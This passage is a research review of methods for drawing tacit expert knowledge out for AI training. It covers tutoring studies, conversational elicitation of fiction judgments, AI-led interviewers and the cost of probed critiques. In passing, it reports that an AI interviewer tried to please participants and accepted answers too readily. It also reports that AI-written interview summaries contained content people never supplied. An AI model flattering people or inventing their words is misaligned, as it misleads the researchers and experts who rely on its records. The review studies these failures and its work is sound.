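Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o general tutoring tips from two university websites. Overall, the resulting replies scored about as well as those based on the inferred steps. They scored lower on usefulness, by 0.404 and 0.603 points, but made up for it mostly in tone. Replies based on the interview scheme were only 0.170 points behind those based on the inferred steps on usefulness. This suggests that they were more useful than replies based on either set of tips, so the teachers had apparently told the interviewers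 something specific to mathematics.

This doesn't show in the overall score, on which the interview scheme did about as well as advice for writing tutors in which the researchers had mechanically replaced words like "writing" with "problem-solving". For critiques, usefulness is a better guide than the overall score. The physician's comment on reply A is valuable because it says the pain may come from the heart, and it would be just as valuable if it were blunt.

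Learning from behaviour also has limits. If the physician rewrites reply A to ask about chest tightness, a model can infer that she was thinking of the heart, but not which cues made her think of it. Many rewrites of varied cases would narrow down the cues, and the number of examples seems to matter. In Cho and colleagues' test, steps inferred from one to three conversations produced replies that scored at or below the teachers' level, while steps inferred from a larger sample consistently scored above it. An interviewer could ask the physician directly, but her answer might not be true.

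### A trial in real lessons

Bridge also became part of a product. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, tested a tool that uses it to help tutors during live chats. When a pupil is stuck, the tutor clicks a button and gets three suggested replies, which the tutor can edit, regenerate or swap for ones based on another strategy. (The researchers say that Bridge used think-aloud protocols, though the original paper describes observations and interviews.)

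The researchers randomly assigned tutors at one company to work with or without the tool for about seven weeks in 2024. In the end, 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils took part. Pupils had to pass a short test at the end of each lesson before moving on. They passed in 62% of sessions with tutors who didn't have the tool and 66% of sessions with tutors who did. Among tutors the company had rated poorly, the pass rates were 56% without the tool and 65% with it. The researchers estimate that the tool costs $20 per tutor per year.

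The researchers had originally planned to judge the tool by end-of-year mathematics scores, but found no significant effect on them. Pupils kept switching between tutors with and without the tool, which made any effect hard to detect.

This is much stronger evidence than ratings of single replies, because it shows that pupils did better. But it doesn't show how much the interviews contributed, since the other tutors had no AI suggestions. In the Bridge study, teachers preferred even GPT-4's unguided replies to those of the original tutors, so a tool that passed on GPT-4's unguided suggestions might have helped pupils too. To find out, the researchers would have needed a third group of tutors with that tool.

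The trial also casts doubt on the gains in caring that Cho and colleagues found. Tutors with Tutor CoPilot more often asked pupils to explain their thinking and gave less generic encouragement. The researchers count both as improvements, and they give "That's a good try!" as an example of low-quality encouragement. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, about 60% of the replies from novices who had read the inferred steps began with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try", which probably raised their scores for caring. The two teams want different things from a tutor, so interviewers can't settle this disagreement by asking better questions.

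### Talking about fiction instead of writing about it

The Bridge team reduced its interviews to short lists of options, whereas Zou and Xu (2026) kept the conversation. They had once built an annotation scheme for fiction with six main dimensions, each split into smaller ones. In *Creative Quality Alignment*, they recall that it failed because annotators would judge that a paragraph didn't work as a whole but couldn't assign the fault to any one dimension. They give no figures for this, but it is plausible.

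They replaced the scheme with the BC Protocol, a voice conversation between an expert and a questioner. The questioner should know enough about the subject to follow the expert, but not so much that the expert's shortcuts seem obvious. The questioner has no list of questions. Zou and Xu think that drawing out tacit knowledge is itself a tacit skill, so they advise developers to focus on choosing the right people. Interviewers who use Applied Cognitive Task Analysis instead rely on prepared questions to make up for a lack of experience.

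The questioner also decides when to stop. Experts tend to stop explaining once an answer seems obvious to them, which may be well before it is clear to anyone else. The questioner should stop when further questions would only lead the expert to make up reasons.

The most demanding questions change something the expert has assumed but not said. In an invented example, an expert says that a detective's silence builds suspense, and the questioner asks whether it still would if readers already knew who the murderer was. This kind of question is a contrast probe used in conversation. Zou and Xu recommend asking it at a natural pause, and at most once for each stretch of reasoning.

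To test the protocol, they had the same expert reason about a set of topics in detective and mystery fiction, both by writing alone and in conversation. This gave them 20 written samples and 20 conversation transcripts. They removed small talk and unnecessary questions from the transcripts but kept the hesitations and changes of mind. Three language models then scored every text from 1 to 5, with no information about how it was produced.

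| Quality | From conversation | Written alone | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 | < 0.001 |
| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 | < 0.001 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 | 0.26 |
| Unstated assumptions made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 | 0.86 |
| Counterfactual density (testing key claims with "what if") | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.10 |

Zou and Xu call the advantage in naturalness overwhelming, but they defined naturalness as the presence of trial and error, hesitation and self-correction. Speech is full of these, writers usually delete them, and the editing rules preserved them. The score may reflect little more than the judges' ability to recognise speech.

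The test also doesn't show that the questions helped, because it mixes the effect of questioning with the effect of speaking. Zou and Xu themselves say that people who talk alone into a recorder leave in far more false starts than people who write. If the expert had also recorded 20 monologues on the same topics, they would have shown what the questioner added.

The two sets of texts tied on unstated assumptions. This result is more relevant, because making those assumptions explicit is the point of the method. Zou and Xu suggest that the scoring instructions were at fault, this expert is unusually explicit even when writing alone, or the pair needed training in how to question. Any of these could be true, though the last fits awkwardly with their advice to choose the right people instead of prescribing a procedure. The simplest explanation is that questioning didn't bring out more of this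 expert's assumptions.

The "what if" questions left little trace either. The conversations scored 1.50 on a scale where 1 means no such reasoning at all.

The published figures for agreement between the three judge models are also hard to interpret. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.38 for unstated assumptions and slightly below zero for everything else, including naturalness. Zou and Xu explain that the measure breaks down when scores barely vary within each set of texts. That would make sense if they had calculated it for each set separately, but across all 40 texts, judges who gave one set about 5 and the other about 1 should have had agreement close to 1. The judges' separate averages suggest that they did agree about naturalness.

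Zou and Xu themselves were the questioner and the expert. Both knew what they hoped to find, so they could easily have written a little more stiffly or talked a little more freely without meaning to. Even if they didn't, a pair who developed the method together can't show how it would work for a physician interviewed by a stranger.

The method does look quick. Recording the 20 conversational samples took about three hours, or nine minutes each. Zou and Xu say the nine minutes includes editing, but recording alone accounts for all of it, so the true figure must be higher. The method also takes two people's time.

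### Training a model on the conversations

The BC Protocol study did not train a model. In the companion paper, Zou and Xu fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 100 samples of the expert's reasoning. They gave it 20 questions about fiction, each with a better and a worse option for the same point in a story, and measured how much more strongly the story's requirements favoured the better option. The average rose from 14.4 before training to 23.9 after (one-sided p = 0.041). There was no significant change on 20 factual questions.

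This is weak evidence. Zou and Xu tested seven saved versions of the model from different stages of training and chose the one with the best statistics on those same 20 questions. Only one of the other six reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only barely (p = 0.049). A fair test would have tried the chosen version on new questions.

In a second test, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the real next passage in 20 pieces of published fiction. They had argued beforehand that an increase would mean the model was more likely to write like good fiction. Instead, the probability it gave to each word or part of a word fell by roughly half, slightly more than it did for news and popular science. They say training had concentrated the model on the kind of judgment in its training data, which made everything else less likely. That is plausible, but the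 probabilities would also have fallen if the model had mainly learned what the transcripts sound like.

In the BC Protocol paper, Zou and Xu mention that small models trained on the interview data kept writing in dialogue form even when the prompt asked for prose. They recommend adding a version of each sample with the same content rewritten as prose or commentary.

*LLMREI* (2025), which describes a program built to interview people about software, reports a similar problem. Models fine-tuned on 50 transcribed interviews by students did worse than models given only written instructions. The researchers mainly blame the uneven quality of the interviews, but also think that the models picked up the informal, unstructured style of speech. The hesitations that Zou and Xu value so highly could therefore make a model worse. A developer can remove them from the training text but keep the recording,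 in case someone later wants to know when the expert hesitated.

Zou and Xu haven't trained one model on the conversations and another on the same expert's solo writing. That comparison would come closest to showing whether the questions were worth asking. The solo texts were denser in information and may well make better training data.

### Critiques, demonstrations and reasoning

None of these projects set out to collect critiques of a model's outputs. They kept other things from their experts:

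| Project | What the experts did | What the researchers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (Bridge) | Rewrote tutors' replies and answered three questions about them | Demonstrations, with labels for each decision |
| Cho and colleagues | Nothing new | Steps inferred from the Bridge demonstrations |
| Zou and Xu (BC Protocol) | Explained creative judgments to a questioner | Reasoning in sentences |

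Tutor CoPilot reused Bridge, so it doesn't add another kind of data.

A demonstration gives a model something to imitate but includes no explanation of what was wrong with the alternative. In Bridge, the teachers must have formed views about the tutors' replies to improve them, but the dataset contains only the improved versions. The closest thing to a critique is the label for the pupil's error, such as "careless", which critiques the pupil's answer rather than the tutor's reply.

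The BC Protocol comes closer. Zou and Xu describe the expert's reasoning as typically a judgment that something doesn't work, followed by the reasons, other considerations and a better choice. This is essentially a critique, although of choices in stories rather than a model's answers. However, they exclude some remarks, including reactions like "this sentence doesn't read right", which they think can't become reusable reasoning. An interviewer trained in Klein's methods would start asking questions when an expert said something like that.

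Cervera (2026), in *Expert Mind*, proposes collecting a wider range of material from engineers in the energy industry before they retire. The engineers would give interviews of 60 to 90 minutes and think aloud while working on real or simulated problems. A language model would then sort the transcripts into facts, decision rules, ways of recognising anomalies, and lessons learned. A chatbot could look these up to answer questions, without any model being trained on them. Cervera has no results yet, and the proposal's accuracy target of more than 85% is only a forecast. The expert would check every item before it goes into the database, which should catch some of the errors introduced when someone else writes up an interview.

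Zou and Xu think the BC Protocol would transfer to medicine and law, and the Tutor CoPilot researchers see potential for their approach in both fields, but neither team has tested this. In their finance study, Ling and colleagues collected critiques of models' answers, but they asked only open questions and didn't follow them up.

The Bridge team came very close to combining the two. For each of 700 conversations, it had a novice's reply, a teacher's better reply, and the teacher's view of the pupil's mistake. If the annotation form had also asked what was wrong with the novice's reply, the team would have had 700 probed critiques, and the extra question would have taken perhaps another minute of each teacher's time.

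## Can a language model conduct the interview?

A form can put one extra question to every annotator, but reading the answer and deciding what to ask next takes an interviewer, and good interviewers are scarce. Klein's team sent two people to most of its fireground interviews, and Zou and Xu rely on a human questioner whose skill they consider tacit. The shortage also limits Descriptive Experience Sampling, a method in which trained interviewers ask people what they were experiencing at random moments of the day. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (Carmon, Bersch and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies using this method rarely have more than ten participants.

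If a language model could do the questioning, a developer could interview a physician about every difficult reply, immediately after she had judged it.

### How an AI interviewer works

The researcher first writes a topic guide with the main questions and perhaps some sample follow-ups. In *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026), one language model reads each answer and writes the next follow-up. A second decides whether the person has already answered the next question, has refused to answer, or has had enough follow-ups on the current one. A third rewords the main questions to fit the conversation.

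Suppose the guide asks the physician what she expected to find in reply A and didn't. She types, "A question about her chest." The first model might then ask what in the patient's message made her expect that. Once she mentions the stairs, the second model might decide that's enough and move on.

Other systems use different rules for follow-ups and stopping. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, define the value of an interview as

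value = α × planned topics covered − β × cost to the person + γ × relevant new topics found

where the researcher chooses the weights α, β and γ. Every few turns, the program simulates several ways the conversation could continue and favours the one with the highest expected value. It stops when no topics are left. In a study with 70 people from seven professions, raters who worked in the same professions thought its interviews were better and more adaptive than those of a simpler AI interviewer.

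The stopping rule can make a model ask similar questions repeatedly. In *From Tacit Knowledge to Structured Documents*, Roudiere and Lento had a model interview 12 employees of their consulting firm about recent projects. After each answer, the program updated a written report and scored it from 0 to 5 on each requirement in a list. It went on to the next section only when every score was at least 4. If an employee couldn't meet a requirement, the program tended to keep asking about it in similar ways. Seven of the 12 locked the section about their own tasks to make the program move on.

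The sessions took 94 minutes on average, while employees had needed four to five hours to write such a report themselves. The reports scored slightly higher than the best of the older ones (6.84 out of 10 against 6.47), but the same model conducted the interviews, wrote the reports and graded them.

### More questions, shorter answers

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI interviewer with human ones. Forty-one university students answered questions in a chat window about a time they had got help with their studies and a time they had needed help but not asked. The researchers randomly assigned 20 students to the AI and 21 to a person, and told each student which kind of interviewer they had. The AI and human interviewers used the same guide.

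| Average per interview | AI-led | Human-led |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters in total | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Length in minutes | 30.3 | 26.7 |
| Specificity of answers (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers (1–5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The AI interviewer got 65% more text by asking more than twice as many questions. Answers to its questions were shorter and scored slightly lower on specificity, a measure of concrete detail, but both differences could be due to chance. However, the study was so small that it could have missed a human advantage of about 0.7 points in specificity, which would matter to anyone who wants detailed critiques.

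Much of the difference in quantity comes from how long the human interviewers took to type. They needed about 39 seconds to read an answer and write the next question, while the model needed three. Over 14 questions, students with a human interviewer waited about nine minutes. Excluding the waiting, students produced roughly 110 characters a minute with either kind of interviewer, so the model doesn't seem to have made them more forthcoming. A person interviewing aloud also wouldn't keep them waiting so long.

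Five students also skipped a total of 22 questions, all in AI-led interviews. They may have felt freer to refuse a machine, or they may have been tired of its questions, since seven of the 20 AI-led interviews reached the maximum of 44 questions. On the first day, the AI interviewer repeated questions and once wrote long passages unrelated to the interview, so Guven and colleagues discarded that day's four AI-led interviews and revised the system.

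The two human interviewers were not experts, though they had training or experience in qualitative interviewing and had practised with the guide. Guven and colleagues say that their results don't show that AI can replace expert interviewers. The human interviewers also had to type, so they couldn't use tone of voice and other ways to build trust. But the AI interviewer ran on a seven-billion-parameter model, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

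Gårdhus and colleagues report similar results from a pilot of AInterviewer with 40 students, in which specificity was 3.5 for the AI interviewer and 3.8 for the human interviewers. Their report is an earlier analysis of the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Predicting decisions from an hour of answers

Long, relevant answers may still lack the information a developer needs. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested whether an interview helps a model predict what a person will decide. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten main questions, each about a different area of the person's psychology, and three to five follow-ups based on the answers. Then it wrote a summary.

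Each participant then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, adapted from research in moral and social psychology. The dilemmas included everyday versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose whom to harm, and decisions about how to divide money. GPT-5 tried to predict each person's answers from different parts of the interview.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
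| Nothing about the person | 0.392 |
| Answers to the ten main questions | 0.395 |
| Full transcript, with adaptive follow-ups | 0.400 |
| The interviewer's summary | 0.388 |
| The other participants' most common answer (no model) | 0.407 |

The interview made almost no difference. Given the margins of error, a gain of more than about three percentage points is unlikely. The follow-ups did contain some information about the participants, because they helped GPT-5 guess each person's Myers-Briggs personality type. With two guesses per person, GPT-5 was right for 54% of participants when it had the follow-ups, compared with 33% when it had only the main answers.

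Adaptive follow-ups were no better than fixed ones. Twenty-six of the participants also answered the same four fixed questions, including one about a compromise they had been forced to make. Accuracy was 0.402 with the adaptive follow-ups and 0.394 with the fixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fixed questions came after the dilemmas, which may have affected the answers. However, Su and colleagues also cite a pre-registered study by Deng and colleagues, in which adaptive AI interviews predicted people's marketing ratings no better than a fixed questionnaire did.

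The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine 453 wrong predictions. For 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. In the rest, GPT-5 had overlooked a relevant passage, failed to combine several, or drawn the wrong conclusion from one.

A weakness of this first audit is that the auditor knew what each person had chosen, and it is easy to find support for an answer you already know. The same auditor found relevant evidence for 63% of 60 correct predictions, compared with 15% of the wrong ones. This difference might suggest that GPT-5 did well whenever the transcript contained evidence.

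Su and colleagues therefore ran a blind audit. The auditor saw only a transcript and a dilemma, not the person's answer or GPT-5's prediction. It recorded whether the transcript contained relevant evidence, how strong that evidence was and which option the evidence favoured, and had to support these judgements with exact quotations. The audit covered all 782 combinations of a participant and a multiple-choice dilemma.

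It found evidence in 52% of them, but only nine contained an explicit statement about the kind of situation in question. GPT-5 was right 43% of the time when there was evidence and 41% when there wasn't, so the apparent benefit in the first audit probably came from hindsight. Where there was evidence, the option it favoured matched the person's actual choice only 35% of the time, while the most common answer among the other participants matched it 48% of the time.

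Language models assigned these labels, and no person checked them. A second model from another company gave similar results. It is hard to say how much better any predictor could have done, because some participants might have answered the dilemmas differently a week later.

### Would experts' interviews predict more?

The people in this study were not experts, and the interviewer asked about their lives rather than about dilemmas like the ones they later faced. A person who says she values loyalty may still choose either side when loyalty conflicts with honesty. In the critical decision method, the interviewer asks about decisions of the same kind as those a developer wants to predict. Su and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which is to ask what people have done and to give them short scenarios that resemble the target decisions.

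Expert knowledge may also transfer better than personal values. If the physician explains that pain on exertion suggests a heart problem, that rule applies to many other patients, and most physicians would agree with it. But where physicians agree, the majority's vote already predicts hers fairly well. Her interview can improve the prediction only where she differs from her colleagues, and those cases are the most like Su and colleagues' dilemmas.

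The fixed follow-up questions were meant to be a step towards asking about real decisions. GPT-5 cited them in 59% of its explanations, compared with 38% for the adaptive ones, but they still didn't help, apparently because a question about a past compromise was too far from the particular dilemmas. An annotation interview could be much closer, because the physician would be talking about the reply in front of her.

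The comparison of follow-ups suggests trying a few well-chosen fixed questions before building an adaptive interviewer. That may not hold for critiques, since an expert who says "this feels off" might well need a follow-up question to identify the particular sentence.

### Has a model run a cognitive task analysis?

No published study seems to have tested whether a language model conducting a full CTA interview notices the steps that experts skip, although some reports suggest otherwise. *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Johnson, 2025) reviews research on AI in CTA and describes an experiment in which AI-led interviews took ten minutes instead of 35 but captured less knowledge.

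Van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach ran the experiment in *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models* (2025). They did base their questions on Applied Cognitive Task Analysis, but ChatGPT answered the questions instead of asking them. Its interviews were presumably short because a chatbot doesn't need time to think or talk. The study had only two human experts, and its subject was a fantasy role-playing game, not the "transportation tasks" Johnson describes. One reviewer noticed that the manuscript used a transportation journal's template, which may explain Johnson's mistake. The journal reviewing the paper rejected it, and another reviewer suggested trying the model as the interviewer.

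Johnson also describes two studies of AI tools. In one, a chatbot interviewed junior clinicians and missed some context that a human interviewer had obtained. In the other, an assistant suggested follow-up questions to a human interviewer, with a small and uncertain benefit. Both are weak evidence because Johnson's reference list includes neither study.

More useful evidence comes from interviews outside CTA. Roudiere and Lento describe a 2025 study by Kuks and colleagues in which a chatbot interviewed experts for a company's knowledge database. The experts liked the interviews, but the summaries had gaps and occasionally contained invented material. Roudiere and Lento also report that LLMREI, the program for interviewing people about software, captured about 70% of the intended requirements in 33 simulated interviews. The researchers knew the requirements in advance, so that figure measures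 what an AI interviewer misses. But people playing a role from a known set of requirements don't have years of automatic skill to put into words.

Models can also skip steps themselves. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, to apply a method for analysing how operators might make mistakes during a nuclear power plant accident. Two specialists in the method found that the model knew a lot about the subject but left out required formal task analysis steps and mixed in concepts from other methods.

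A model's broad knowledge could still be an advantage. Klein's interviewers had to learn about firefighting before they could notice an option that Captain F had overlooked. A current model can already list the usual questions about jaw pain and could compare them with what the physician mentions. But it might then ask, "Did you also consider her age?" and the physician could say yes without having considered it.

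### Leading questions

Language models tend to agree with people, which is a serious fault in an interviewer. Carmon and colleagues saw this when they worked with Russell Hurlburt, who created Descriptive Experience Sampling, to build an AI interviewer for the method. They first gave a model transcripts of expert interviews and told it to imitate Hurlburt's style. The model drifted from the moment in question, missed unclear descriptions, accepted answers too readily and tried to please the participants.

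They replaced imitation with a fixed sequence of judgments. Before each question, the model rates the last answer on up to 11 qualities, such as whether the person separates what she experienced from what she inferred. It then updates three lists: what the interview has established, what is still uncertain and what has been ruled out. New information normally starts as uncertain. The model then chooses a weak point and asks one question about it. The instructions forbid it to praise answers, confirm the person's interpretations or argue when the person says "I don't know".

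The model also has to treat a fluent answer as vague until the person gives concrete details. This rule would suit critiques because a confident phrase like "clinically inadequate" can sound more informative than it is. Under these rules, if the physician agreed that the patient's age had mattered, but only after the model suggested it, the point should stay on the uncertain list.

Carmon and colleagues tested the system on old transcripts, simulated participants and other researchers, but they have not yet compared its interviews with those of experts. Replaying old transcripts can show whether the model chooses the same kind of question as a human interviewer at a given point, but not how people would respond to the model's own questions.

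Even a follow-up question that sounds natural can assume something the person hasn't said. In a screenshot of the interface in Guven and colleagues' study, someone says they first thought about the green transition at about 20. The interviewer then asks which specific event or experience led them to do so. (The caption doesn't say whether a person or the model wrote the question.) There may have been no such event, but the question encourages the person to name one.

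### What gets lost or added in the summary

A model can also change the physician's answers when it writes them up. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 66 software practitioners and students for 10 to 15 minutes each, then wrote a summary for each participant to send to the researchers. Most participants liked the process, though 19 found the questions generic and 18 found the interview too shallow. Sixty-one of the summaries had the expected format, but the researchers didn't collect the full conversations, so they couldn't check whether the summaries were accurate.

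In Roudiere and Lento's study, employees reviewed each section of their reports, and some found content they had never supplied. A physician could review a summary of her critique in the same way, but she may approve a plausible sentence she never said, especially at the end of a long day.

Models that analyse existing transcripts have a mixed record. In *Comparison of human and AI-driven interview data analysis in industrial work context*, two researchers with over 20 years' experience and ChatGPT 5 Pro separately analysed interviews with five workers who had used a crane. The model's findings largely matched the researchers', but it linked one worker's comment to the wrong technology. A model that made the same mistake with the physician's interview could attach her objection to reply B instead of reply A.

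*Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) found larger differences with an older model, GPT-4o. Human analysts identified three themes that the model missed. They also chose longer excerpts, which often included hesitations and the interviewer's words, while the model mostly left these out. In a probed critique, a hesitation may mark where the expert began to doubt the text, and readers need the interviewer's question to tell whether the expert raised a point herself or agreed when the interviewer suggested it.

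A summary can also get the facts right but leave out the reasoning. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) compared a model's notes on 224 research papers with notes by experts. The model's notes were mostly accurate, but they captured the gist and left out finer steps in the researchers' thinking. Similarly, "Misses possible cardiac cause" would be an accurate summary of the physician's interview, but she would have written the same thing without being interviewed.

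A developer can guard against invented content by requiring an exact quotation for every point, as Su and colleagues did in their audits. Software checked each quotation against the transcript and found no mismatches. A model can still misread a genuine quotation, so the developer should keep the recording and store the interviewer's question next to each answer.

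## How would interview probes fit into paid annotation, and how could the result be tested?

A company could start by adding five probes to its existing annotation form. In an invented example, a mother writes to a chatbot about her 19-year-old son, who has type 1 diabetes. He has been vomiting since last night and can't eat, so he has stopped taking his insulin until he can. He is sleepy and breathing fast, and his sister had a stomach bug last week. The chatbot replies that he has probably caught the bug. It recommends sips of water, rest and plain food, says he can restart his insulin when he is eating again, and suggests calling a doctor if he is still vomiting tomorrow.

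A triage nurse, who decides how urgently people need care, rejects the reply. In the comment box she writes, "Unsafe. He needs to go to hospital now, not tomorrow." Then she answers the probes. The sentences in italics contain a cue that was not in her comment and that someone else can check.

| Probe | The nurse's answer | How to check the cue |
|---|---|---|
| What did you notice first? | "*He's stopped his insulin.* People think no food means no insulin, but he still needs some." | It is in the mother's message |
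| What did you expect to find that wasn't there? | "*A question about ketones. And is he keeping any water down?*" | Neither question is in the reply |
| What would a new nurse have accepted? | "The sips and the rest, because they're right for a stomach bug. *She'd put the breathing down to a fever.*" | The fast breathing is in the message |
| What would reverse your verdict? | "*If he was still taking his insulin, wide awake, breathing normally and low on ketones, he could stay at home and we'd ring back in a few hours.*" | The sleepiness is in the message, and a developer can write the changed case and show it to her |
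| Have you seen a similar case? | "A student whose flatmates thought he was hung over. He was breathing like he'd just run upstairs, and he ended up in intensive care." | Nobody else can check it |

Ketones are acids that build up in the blood when the body runs short of insulin, and they can kill. The nurse's comment contains the right verdict but none of the evidence for it. Her answers add five cues: the stopped insulin, the two missing questions, the fast breathing and the sleepiness. (Whether these really decided her verdict is a separate matter, which contrast probes can test.)

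The example overstates how much the probes add, since a real nurse might have written "stopped insulin, ketones?" without prompting, and a current model could work out most of the rest. To measure what the probes add before paying for many answers, a developer can give a strong model the case and the nurse's short comment, have it answer the five probes as the nurse would, and compare its answers with hers. If the nurse rarely says anything the model didn't, the probes aren't worth her time.

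The question about a similar case is probably the one to drop, because Klein's fire commanders could rarely name one. Answers may also describe real patients who never agreed to appear in training data, like the student in the nurse's story.

### Three formats

The cheapest format is a form with fixed written probes, because nobody else has to take part. The nurse's five answers total about 100 words, which would take her just under two minutes to type at average speed, plus time to think.

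The main problem with a form is boredom. In the chatbot project that Szymanski and colleagues observed, teaching consultants typed replies to a program that played an instructor asking for advice. One consultant worked for 15 to 20 minutes at a time, got through two or three conversations before the problems became repetitive, and chose the more interesting ones to stay engaged. Answering the same five questions about every output would probably become tiresome even sooner. A developer could show each expert one or two randomly chosen probes per case and still collect answers to every probe across several experts.

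The same consultant said speaking would hold their attention longer. In a spoken format, the nurse would read the reply silently, vote, and then talk through her verdict with the text in front of her. A model would ask two or three follow-up questions. Saying 100 words takes under 40 seconds.

The drawback of speech is that the transcripts need cleaning. In 2025, the chatbot's developers recorded a few staged consultations, with four people playing the clients, and found that removing fillers and short answers took too much editing. They switched to typing, and 18 experts produced more than 130 conversations. A model can now do much of the editing, although it may add things the expert never said.

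The most expensive format is a live interview, in which a person who knows something about the field questions the expert. It makes sense only for a small share of cases, so the developer has to choose those cases well.

### Which cases deserve an interview?

Disagreement between experts suggests that a case is worth discussing, but it is too common to be the only way to choose cases. In the pilot of their finance study, Ling and colleagues found that one answer won more than 60% of the votes on only 25 of 101 questions, and that low agreement often came from legitimate differences in how to approach the question. If two analysts disagree because they want different kinds of brief, their disagreement may reveal little about either brief.

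The developer can narrow the choice by interviewing one expert from each side and asking each what would reverse their verdict. If the nurse and a colleague both say "high ketones", they agree on the medicine but have read the case differently. If they name different things, they have different standards, which the developer needs to know before averaging their votes. Ling and colleagues also asked participants whether each question was relevant to their own job, which would help the developer decide whom to interview.

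Fast, confident rejections are also worth investigating. An expert who rejects a long reply in 20 seconds has probably recognised something in it, and people leave out what they recognised when they explain their decisions. But she may have been careless, so the developer should first check that a second expert also rejected the reply. Measuring speed is better than asking for a confidence rating, because asking about confidence can change people's answers.

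A developer could also choose cases where the expert disagrees with a model that grades outputs, since her reasons are more likely to contain information the model lacks than in cases where they agree. When the experts in Szymanski and colleagues' study compared their own assessments with an automated judge's scores, the mismatches led them to try to clarify the wording of the criteria.

Some of the interviews should cover cases picked at random, whatever rule selects the rest. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the rule finds better cases than random selection would.

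### What a probed critique has to be worth

Suppose, for illustration, that an expert costs $100 an hour and an interviewer costs $60. At the pace of the finance study, the expert alone writes about 24 short critiques an hour, at just over $4 each. If she works with the interviewer and they produce 15 samples an hour, the middle of the range that Zou and Xu give for their method, each probed critique costs about $11 before editing. It then has to be worth about 2.6 short critiques to justify the extra cost.

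The general formula is

break-even value = (1 + interviewer's wage ÷ expert's wage) × (short critiques per hour ÷ probed critiques per hour)

which in this case is 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56.

Fifteen cases an hour is probably too optimistic. That rate allows only a minute or two more per case than the finance professionals took without follow-up questions, and Zou and Xu themselves needed about three hours to record 20 samples. The table includes both rates and guesses for the other two formats.

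| Format | Expert's minutes per case | Cost per case | Cost in short critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short unprompted critique | 2.5 | $4.17 | 1.0 |
| Fixed written probes (guess) | 5.5 | $9.17 | 2.2 |
| Spoken commentary, questions from a model (guess) | 7 | $11.67 | 2.8 |
| Live interview, 15 an hour | 4 | $10.67 | 2.6 |
| Live interview, 20 in three hours | 9 | $24.00 | 5.8 |

These thresholds are high if the only benefit is more content. In the study of emergency airway surgery, prompting raised the average number of steps a surgeon described from 20 to 31. If critiques grew in the same proportion and cost 2.6 times as much, each extra point would cost nearly three times as much as one the expert volunteered. That could still be worth paying, since a developer who already has many requests for clearer headings would pay three times as much for a point about insulin.

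### What experts actually earn

The assumed $100 is within the typical range for this work but above the median. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a live listing on the job board AITraining.jobs, showed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with typical pay between $35 and $150. These figures cover all kinds of AI training work, including transcription and basic labelling.

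Rates for specialists vary enormously between platforms. The same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* compares each platform's median advertised rate on 4 December:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
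| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

The spread exists partly because platforms hire in different countries, but among roles open to US residents in law, medicine and finance combined, the medians still ran from $24 to $300. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports individual offers from recruiters of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics. These are all advertised rates, which don't show how many hours anyone gets.

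The $60 for an interviewer is a rougher guess. The closest match is AITraining.jobs' *Technical Interviewer, AI Expert at Weekday, $50–$60/hr*, a single listing for about ten hours a week.

Live interviews make the most sense with the most expensive experts, while written probes suit the rest. If an interviewer costs $60 an hour and the pace is 15 samples an hour, a critique from a live interview has to be worth 4.2 short ones when the expert earns $37 an hour, but only 1.8 when she earns $400.

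### How pay and supervision affect the answers

An expert paid a flat rate per item loses money by answering probes carefully. If she earns $4.17 per case and the probes add three minutes to each one, her pay falls from $100 an hour to about $45. She can avoid this by typing "nothing" in answer to all five probes. Paying by the hour removes that incentive but gives her no reason to work quickly.

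Typed answers may come from a chatbot. A minimum length produces padding, but without one, people skip the harder questions. In the finance study, participants left blank almost one in ten of the comments on improvements, but only eight of the thousands of comments on what they liked. Ling and colleagues suggest that the answers being reviewed may already have been good, or that people put less effort into describing faults. A blank could mean either, so a form should have separate options for "I looked and found nothing" and "I can't say".

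A company could pay experts a bonus when a colleague who reads only the case and the critique can work out which way the expert voted and how strongly. This might work better than a bonus for each cue that a reviewer confirms, which would lead experts to list every trivial cue they could find. Padding a critique wouldn't help an expert earn the first bonus, but inventing a plausible reason would.

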